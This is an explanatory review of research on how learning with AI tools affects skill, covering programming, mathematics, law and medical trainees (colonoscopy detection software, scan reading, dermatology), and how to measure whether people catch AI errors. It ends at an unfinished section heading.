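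Trainees can use AI and still do their own thinking. Kimberly Lomis, who leads the association's work on innovation in medical education, told Garvey that very few of the residents she talks to use AI to get a quick answer. She said most use it for administrative tasks, or to test their ideas and deepen their understanding. This is encouraging, but residents who copy answers from AI may be less likely to mention it to someone in her position.

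Even administrative work can involve some thinking. A resident who writes up a patient with chest pain has to decide which symptoms matter and what they suggest, but learns little from re-entering the patient's address. AI tools can now listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Bruce Levy, who directs a training programme in clinical informatics at Geisinger in Pennsylvania, asks whether residents should have to show that they can write a note before they use one of these tools. Lomis proposes checking whether each task that AI might remove teaches something and, if so, how else residents could learn it.

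Surveys would need more specific questions to measure how much thinking residents are outsourcing to AI. A resident counts as a user whether they work out a diagnosis and then ask AI to criticise it, or ask AI for the diagnosis before examining the patient. A survey could ask residents in how many of their last ten cases they had settled on an answer before they saw the AI's.

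## What happens to skill when people learn programming, law or mathematics with AI?

Experiments can show whether trainees who use AI are still learning, which surveys can't. Researchers randomly choose some people to use AI while they learn or practise something, then take the AI away and test everyone. They have now run such experiments in programming, mathematics, law and general university study, with conflicting results.

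### Learning a new code library

In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported on 52 programmers who learned Trio, a Python library that lets a program do other work while it waits. All used Python at least once a week, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, one of which had to print a line every second while other functions ran. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

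Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested concepts, reading code and finding errors in it, which Shen and Tamkin chose because people need these skills to supervise code that AI writes. The AI group averaged about 50%. The other group probably averaged about 65%, since the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives that group's average as 67% in its summary of the study. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than roughly three quarters of the people who had coded without AI.

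The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people with AI had less practice at fixing errors. The median number of errors was one in the AI group and three in the other group. Some errors were mistyped names, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as calling a function without making the program wait for it. A programmer who fixes one of those alone has to work out an idea that the quiz later covers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

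### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
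| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with a question or two, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. The two who scored 86% may have been more curious, and might have done just as well without AI. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish that the way people used AI caused their scores. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the average person without AI, so the table is better evidence that some uses do no harm than that any use helps.

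Some people typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. This took longer, but they did no better on the quiz.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz straight after the task. They were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who would need it at work the next day. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. Only four had fewer than four years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

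It was also hard to keep people from using AI. In two early pilots, 35% and then about 25% of participants told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Other online studies without such checks may underestimate AI's effect if some of their "no AI" group used it too.

### Coding agents and later tests

With a chat assistant, the programmer still has to put the code together, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Some had an agent, and the others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and would only supply generic snippets of up to five lines.

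The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about their own code (d above 0.8). All the students then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better because they started from better code. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the students who had used the agent did worse.

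With the agent, students who knew little about web programming also submitted games as good as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their own games less well. A teacher who marked only the games would have missed this difference.

Balepur and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that people can learn to check code only by checking it. Students who approved the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who let changes through automatically, though they also knew more to begin with. But even these students understood their code less well on average than those who had written theirs with the chatbot. The study had no group without AI, and it tested students' understanding of a program they had made that day, which is a narrower skill than programming.

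For *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and two colleagues gave 55 students three programming exercises in C to do with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the web search group 69%, but the ChatGPT group remembered less about them immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, which suggests that the ChatGPT group took in less at the start and didn't forget any faster. The memory questions mixed general programming concepts with details of the exercises, so a student could do badly on them and still be able to write a similar program. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier experiment in which AI made no significant difference to what Python beginners retained after a week.

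Studies of working programmers cover much longer periods but don't measure unaided skill, for example whether a developer who has used an agent for two years can still find a bug without it. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers and found that those who used AI wrote and deleted much more code. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time but asked how they felt their work had changed.

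### Mathematics practice and giving up

AI can also affect people's willingness to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had been given AI solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

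In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This was a flaw, because weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the group without AI. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but the difference wasn't significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the problems and skipped 8%, while the group without AI solved 89% and skipped 1%.

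These adults had learned fractions at school, and they can't have lost the skill in 15 minutes. The people without AI were better practised, because they had just done a dozen problems on their own and seen the correct answer to any they got wrong. The others had just lost a tool that gave them answers in seconds, and their pay didn't depend on how well they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They tested people only immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day.

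Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment in Turkish high schools, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 pupils took part over a semester, and those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without it. In a later exam without AI, they did 17% worse. Other pupils used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions, which partly reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues.

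Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside experiments, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot more easily than a problem that involves reading and moving a graph on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% for high-school students and did not detectably change for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In a separate set of placement tests, response times on word problems also fell, but only when the tests were unsupervised.

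The supervised tests also suggest that students were learning less. Their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of getting a problem right would now have about a 64% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI.

It is hard to think of anything except AI that would make students worse at word problems when supervised and better when unsupervised. But Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students. The estimated fall is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, though the company doesn't obviously gain from this result.

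### When students learned more with AI

By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use any AI tool they liked. On a test immediately afterwards, without AI, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their first essays were not clearly better than the other group's, but those they wrote a week later without AI were clearer and more relevant.

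Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to cheat on the test that followed. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the first day's gain.

How students used AI also mattered. About half of those who used it asked it mainly to explain things, and about a third had it do the work. The second group's essays were much better on the first day, but this advantage was gone a week later. On the tests, both groups scored higher than students without AI on the first day. A week later, the gain looked larger for those who had asked for explanations. These comparisons are imprecise, and students again chose how to use AI.

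Both this experiment and Shen and Tamkin's gave people 35 minutes and GPT-4o, so the difference in results probably comes from which work AI took over. The Middlebury students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, and their test covered the facts and concepts they had been reading about. For the programmers, writing and fixing the code themselves was the practice they most needed for the quiz, and AI took over some of it.

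Other studies of university students also have mixed results. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), Barcaui had 120 undergraduates study with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Researchers at UMass Amherst allowed AI in one section of a course and banned it in another, and found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. With only 57 students in the two sections, they could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. Students in the section that allowed AI also received guidance on using it and had to disclose when they did.

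### Law students

Most experiments with law students measure only the work they do with AI. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 helped students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that it made realistic legal tasks much faster but improved the quality of the work only slightly. In a trial described in Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025), newer tools did improve quality. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, studied whether training 164 law students to use AI made it more useful to them in an exam. These results could help a law firm decide whether to buy the software, but they don't show what the students could do without it.

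One trial did test this, with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Four professors at the University of Minnesota published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, and one of them, Daniel Schwarcz, explains the design in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The students first read a set of legal materials and summarized the rules, half of them using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Then, without AI, they all answered multiple-choice questions and wrote a memo applying the rules to a new situation. Finally, everyone used AI to revise the memo.

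Students who had used AI for the summary wrote better memos once they lost access to it. The professors had expected them to struggle, because they would not have absorbed the rules. These students' summaries had also been 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. When the professors adjusted for the quality of the summaries, the advantage in the memos disappeared. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rules, and that this understanding carried over to the memos. That seems likely, but a good summary doesn't prove that the student understood it, because AI helped to produce it.

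The students were told to read the materials, check the AI's summary against them and ask about anything unclear. Then they had to apply the rules themselves. The trial had no group that skipped both steps, as a junior lawyer does when asking AI for the finished memo. It also lasted only three hours, and the students already had at least a year of legal training. Schwarcz remains wary of giving AI to first-year students. He considers the long-term effects the bigger risk and says there are still no data on them.

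When students revised their memos with AI in the final task, weak memos tended to improve, but some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students accepted changes that made their writing less precise. Chance could also produce this pattern, because some memos score highly partly through luck, such as a generous marker, and those tend to score lower the next time whatever the student does. Since everyone had AI for the revision, the trial can't separate these explanations.

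### Who does the reasoning?

Most of these results make sense if AI harms learning when it does the reasoning learners will later need, but does little harm, or even helps, when learners do that reasoning themselves. The Turkish pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 could get solutions without working them out, whereas the Minnesota students had AI explain the rules but applied them alone.

Some of the evidence that asking AI for hints instead of answers protects learning is weaker than it looks, because people choose how to use AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. But the 37 people who had access to AI and said they never used it solved 89%. Since they had also worked without AI, their 12-point lead over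 the group without access must come from chance or from differences between the people in the two groups. The same could be true of some of the gap between people who ask for hints and people who ask for answers.

Experiments that assign people to different kinds of AI avoid this problem. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, AI that gave hints did less damage than AI that gave unrestricted answers. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a trial in which 54 people learned programming with a plain chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or a system with a workbench where they wrote, ran and debugged code. They tackled two unfamiliar problems a week later. The workbench group made the largest gains, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the workbench was better than ordinary practice.

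Contractor and Reyes also compared 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by a modest 0.18 standard deviations. Learning often suffered when AI could do the practice for the learner and improved when it acted as a coach. The experiments differ in many other ways, including subject and age group, but they make it hard to argue that AI always harms learning.

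A trainee who looks busy may be leaving the reasoning to AI. The four programmers who kept asking AI to fix or check their code sent it between five and 15 messages each and took longer than any other group. They had the lowest scores on the quiz, though a manager might have thought they were working hard to learn Trio.

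## What happens to medical trainees who learn with AI?

In programming and mathematics, researchers learned most from testing people after taking the AI away. Experiments with medical trainees usually omit this test, so they show how well trainees work with AI, which matters to patients, but not whether the trainees are learning.

The most evidence comes from colonoscopy, where *computer-aided detection* (CADe) software analyses the scope's video and marks suspected polyps on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The doctors ranged from novices to independent practitioners who had done up to 2,000 colonoscopies. These doctors found at least one adenoma in 46% of patients with CADe and 38% without it. The pooled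 estimate, which compares patients only within each trial, is a difference of about seven percentage points, or one extra patient with an adenoma found for every 15 examined.

CADe made no detectable difference to how many advanced adenomas (those that are large or have other worrying features) doctors found, but these were too rare for a firm conclusion. In one of the trials, doctors using CADe removed more tissue that turned out to be neither cancerous nor precancerous.

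None of the five trials later tested the doctors without CADe. Suppose a trainee finds adenomas in 46% of patients after a year with the software. If the software were then turned off, the trainee might find them in 42%, having learned from its markers, or in 34%, having stopped searching carefully. We can't tell from these trials which is more likely. Altal and colleagues call CADe's effect on later independent skill the most important unanswered question in this literature. They also cite research in which trainees' detection rates varied widely and improved little after training ended, so poor habits from training could last for much of a career.

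### Two Polish studies with opposite results

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced computer-aided detection (CADe) in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

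None of the 19 doctors was a trainee. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years' experience, so the study is about deskilling, not never-skilling. It may not even show a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and a less focused doctor may still know how to spot a polyp.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, during the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have withdrawn the scope faster. The team adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no withdrawal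 times, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

On days with AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If their skill or attention had declined, AI might have made up for only part of the loss. But if the patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have been lower with or without AI.

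In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks that some differences between the patients probably remain despite the adjustments. She also points out that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group.

The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at those centres than at the others, but not why the average for all four fell.

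The adenoma detection rate of the five female doctors dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them patients of the women. If a general human tendency to lean on AI caused the drop, it would probably be more similar in women and men, although 19 doctors are too few to be sure.

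Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed beginners into unaided practice. Six doctors at one Polish centre learned colonoscopy by doing at least 500 supervised procedures each. Three trained with computer-aided detection, using the same Olympus system as in Budzyń and colleagues' study, and three trained without it. The team then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer withdrawing the scope, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

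The study compared only two groups of three doctors, so it is hard to tell whether CADe caused the difference in ADR. The confidence interval for that difference is narrow (2.9 to 7.6 points) because the study included 6,000 patients, but having so many patients mainly makes the measurement of these six doctors' performance more precise.

Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If this means that trainees' true rates have a standard deviation of about six points, the average ADRs of two groups of three, picked at random and trained identically, would differ by five points or more about 30% of the time. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had beaten all three others on ADR, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

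The six doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, either. They had several mentors, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite evidence that trainees detect more adenomas under mentors who are good at detecting them. The centre also had no record of the trainees' detection rates during training, so we can't see when the two groups' rates diverged.

Both Polish results could be right. CADe might teach beginners what polyps look like while making experienced doctors, who already know, less attentive when it is off.

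### Newer follow-ups

The fullest follow-up so far is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before CADe was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They used the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm as their measure instead of the ADR, which requires a laboratory result.

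Seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began. Their detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with CADe, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. The final rate is weak evidence that they kept some of the gain, because three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had below-average detection rates. Once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, the rates in the first and last phases were almost the same.

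Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw neither upskilling nor deskilling. However, their estimate for the less experienced doctors is compatible with an unaided rate of about 27% to 39% after CADe, so it doesn't rule out a moderate loss or gain. The last phase also came about 17 months after the first, on average, and these doctors might have improved over that time without CADe, so a flat result could hide some harm. A comparison group that never used CADe would have helped to settle this.

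The six experienced doctors also changed little, from 28.3% before CADe to 27.2% after its removal. Pedersen and colleagues think this may differ from the Polish result because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish decline may be temporary and disappear once doctors work without AI for a while. That would reassure hospitals that remove CADe, but few plan to, and doctors who use it on most days might still do worse when it is unavailable.

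A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% kept improving in colonoscopies done without computer-aided detection (CADe), while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study was done at one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the CADe system on its team. The better doctors might also have improved over the three years if they had never used CADe. The editorial wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was worst among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were veterans.

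*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, reports finding direct evidence on deskilling only in Budzyń and colleagues' study, but it overlooks the Norwegian and Japanese results. In a reply to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two co-authors call the study "hypothesis-generating" and agree that evidence on less experienced doctors is scarce. One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

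### Medical students reading lung scans

*Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI both as a teaching aid and as a working tool. The participants were 336 second-year medical students at West China Hospital who had little or no skill at diagnosing lung cancer from scans. After a one-hour lecture, they all watched a 25-minute recorded workshop in which an expert went through the scans of ten real patients. Half the students saw a version in which an AI system's annotations outlined each nodule and gave its measurements and estimated probability of cancer. All the students then judged whether nodules on 30 new scans were cancerous, half of each group with the AI's annotations and half without.

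The results reported by He and colleagues work out as follows:

| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Scans judged correctly | Cancers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | 79% |
| Yes | No | 71% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 71% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 83% |

This experiment did test unaided skill, but only to see how it was affected by AI in the workshop. Among students who took the test without AI, those who had seen the annotated scans got slightly more answers right. They scored 97.6 against 77.1 on the study's main measure, which also counted their confidence in each answer. So the annotations probably taught them something. But these students also missed more cancers, and did better overall only because they were less likely to call a harmless nodule cancer. A hospital might not want fewer false alarms if it means missing more cancers.

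The "tutor" was also a human lecturer explaining the AI's annotations, which is different from a trainee using the software alone. The students who used AI as a tool during the test were not tested without it afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether using it helped or harmed their own skill. No one was retested weeks later.

The AI was wrong on about five of the 30 scans. Students who had it during the test overruled these errors about two-thirds of the time, whether or not their workshop had included AI. Those whose workshop had included AI were more likely to accept its correct advice.

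### Radiology residents reading chest X-rays

In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) studied eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays. They had no AI for 50 X-rays, could click a button to see the AI's scores for another 50, and saw the scores on the screen from the start for the other 50. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores 70% of the time.

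The residents' scores were closer to those of an expert panel when they had AI, and the residents agreed with one another more. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among them rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with the button and 0.81 with the scores always visible. But eight people who see the same suggested answer will tend to agree more even if none of them has learned anything.

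Despite its title, the study didn't test whether the residents gained or lost skill from using AI. To test that, the residents would have had to score more X-rays without AI afterwards, preferably alongside a comparison group that had practised without it. The X-rays they did read without AI only show how they performed without help.

Savardi and colleagues also examined what happened when the AI was wrong. The total score runs from 0 to 18, and five experts considered an error of up to two points acceptable. When the AI's error was slightly more than two points, the residents' errors grew with it. Once the AI's error exceeded three points, the residents' errors stopped growing, which the team interprets as resilience, but they still averaged nearly three points. The AI's influence may not explain all of this error, because X-rays that mislead the AI may also be hard for people, and the residents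 didn't score the same ones without AI.

Most of the residents said that in clinical practice they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own. Research on the generation effect suggests that they learn from forming their own score, and this order would keep that step.

### How a marker might teach, or get in the way

CADe could give trainees some of the feedback they lack when they miss a polyp. When it marks a flat, pale patch that a trainee was about to pass, the trainee can look again, remove the polyp and later read the lab report. After enough of these corrections, the trainee may start to notice such patches without CADe.

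The markers may also make trainees examine the bowel more slowly. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts build a habit of thorough inspection, and that even false alarms may help, because trainees must look closely to dismiss them. The longer withdrawal times of their AI-trained doctors fit this idea, but a careful mentor could have taught the same habit.

CADe can only mark what appears on camera, though. If a trainee doesn't look behind a fold in the bowel, the software can't mark a polyp there. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn doctors when they expose the bowel wall poorly or withdraw the scope too quickly. A trainee who takes an unmarked screen as a sign that all is well could learn to be satisfied with an incomplete examination.

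Levartovsky and Kopylov worry mainly that doctors will end up looking for markers instead of polyps. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues. When CADe was on, people's eyes travelled less across the image, and they more often mistook normal bowel lining for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Neither experiment shows how long such changes last after the AI is gone.

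Van de Sande and colleagues are not as worried that people look around the screen less. They argue that doctors who can rely on a marker may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which lesions matter. They call this *skill reallocation* and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

Finding a polyp involves bringing it into view, searching the image and recognising what is there. CADe might improve recognition while weakening search, so a trainee could become better at identifying flat polyps but notice fewer of them without a marker. The overall ADR might then hardly change, even though the trainee had got better at recognition and worse at search.

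### The trial that would separate learning from dependence

Altal and colleagues propose a trial that would assign trainees to different amounts of CADe during training and then test them without it. People who evaluate training simulators already apply this standard when they check whether skills carry over to real patients.

The trial would need to randomise trainees as well as patients. In many CADe trials, the same doctor examines some patients with the software and some without, so anything the doctor learns from it can affect both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in either order. These could work for experienced doctors whose attention recovers after they stop using AI. They suit beginners less well, because those who learn to recognise flat polyps in the first half will still recognise them in the second.

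Both groups should do the same number of colonoscopies under similar supervision, one with CADe and one without. All the trainees would then do, say, their next 200 colonoscopies without it. An expert could examine each patient again straight afterwards, as in two of the trials that Altal and colleagues pooled, to show how many adenomas the trainees missed. This is a better measure than the ADR alone because it depends less on how many adenomas the patients have.

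We can estimate roughly how many trainees this would take. As before, suppose that their true ADRs have a standard deviation of six points. With 200 colonoscopies each and an ADR of around 30%, chance adds an error of about 3.2 points to each trainee's measured rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points between the groups:

trainees per group ≈ 16 × (6² + 3.2²) / 5² ≈ 30

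The 16 is the usual multiplier for this chance of success and the conventional significance threshold. Even if each trainee did 1,000 colonoscopies, the trial would need about 24 trainees per group, because trainees would still differ from one another. None of the five trials had more than 22 doctors in total, so several hospitals would probably have to work together.

Altal and colleagues would also measure trainees' withdrawal technique, their reactions to false alarms and, where possible, their eye movements. These measurements could show whether CADe had improved recognition while weakening search. The analysis shouldn't simply adjust for withdrawal time, because slower, more careful inspection may be what trainees learn from CADe.

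The timing of the tests also matters. If the CADe-trained group did worse in the first week without CADe but caught up within a month with no extra teaching, they had probably just got used to waiting for markers. A gap that lasted six months would look more like never-skilling.

Some hospitals may hesitate to train doctors without CADe, since it finds more adenomas. But Zhou notes that the American Gastroenterological Association's 2025 guideline made no recommendation on CADe because its long-term effect on bowel cancer and deaths is so uncertain. Hospitals can therefore still justify training a group without it, though this will be harder if CADe becomes standard care.

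## Can people catch errors in work they have never done themselves?

Testing trainees without AI shows whether they can do the work themselves. But hospitals and law firms will mostly want them to check work that AI has already done, and people who do the work well may not be good at checking it. To find out whether they are, researchers need to measure how well people catch errors, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

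### Measuring how well people catch errors

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. One trainee accepts every reading and is therefore 98.0% accurate, the same as the AI. A second trainee corrects 12 of the 20 errors but wrongly rejects 10 of the 980 correct readings. That leaves 980 + 12 − 10 = 982 correct, or 98.2%. A hospital would barely notice the difference in accuracy, although the second trainee caught most of the errors and the first caught none.

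The *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that a checker notices, is 0% for the first trainee and 60% for the second. Someone who rejects everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so we also need the *false alarm rate*, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the checker rejects. For the second trainee this is 10 out of 980, or about 1%.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, or how well someone can tell wrong outputs from right ones:

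d' = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For the second trainee, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(1%) is −2.33, so d' is about 2.6. A checker who rejected right and wrong outputs equally often would have a d' of 0.

A third trainee, who is much quicker to object, shows why sensitivity is worth separating from caution:

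| Trainee | Errors caught | Correct readings rejected | Final accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Second | 12 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.2% | 60% | 1% | 2.6 |
| Third | 18 of 20 | 100 of 980 | 89.8% | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |

The second and third trainees are equally good at telling errors from correct readings, but the third rejects readings on less evidence. If a rejection only sends the scan to a senior for another look, catching six more errors may justify 90 extra false alarms. But the third trainee does far more harm than good if every wrong rejection leads to a wrong diagnosis, which is the assumption behind the accuracy column.

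Real errors may be so rare that measuring a catch rate takes a very long time. If 1,000 scans contain 20 errors and a trainee catches 12 of them, the trainee's true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Experimenters therefore usually plant many more errors than a working AI would make, which can change how people behave. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that an unusually high share of cancers in a reading list may change how readily a radiologist flags a scan. People who expect frequent errors may catch a larger share of them than they would at work.

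Professional exams don't yet measure any of this. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology AI training and assessment*, suggest that the British radiology fellowship exam could include some X-rays with an incorrect AI reading. They would keep AI out of an earlier test, which trainees take before working on call.

### How a better average can hide missed errors

Doctors can become more accurate overall with AI while getting worse on the cases where it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

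The counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. These are the cases where patients would most need a human checker. The physicians were right in 48 of them (52%) before seeing CORA's answer and in only 31 (34%) afterwards, although AI improved their average accuracy across all cases by almost 12 percentage points.

The cited passages seem to have mattered a great deal. When physicians had the right answer but thought a passage supported CORA's wrong one, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the passages supported CORA's. These numbers are small, and the team did not vary the quality of the passages at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for CORA's.

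### Does experience protect people from wrong advice?

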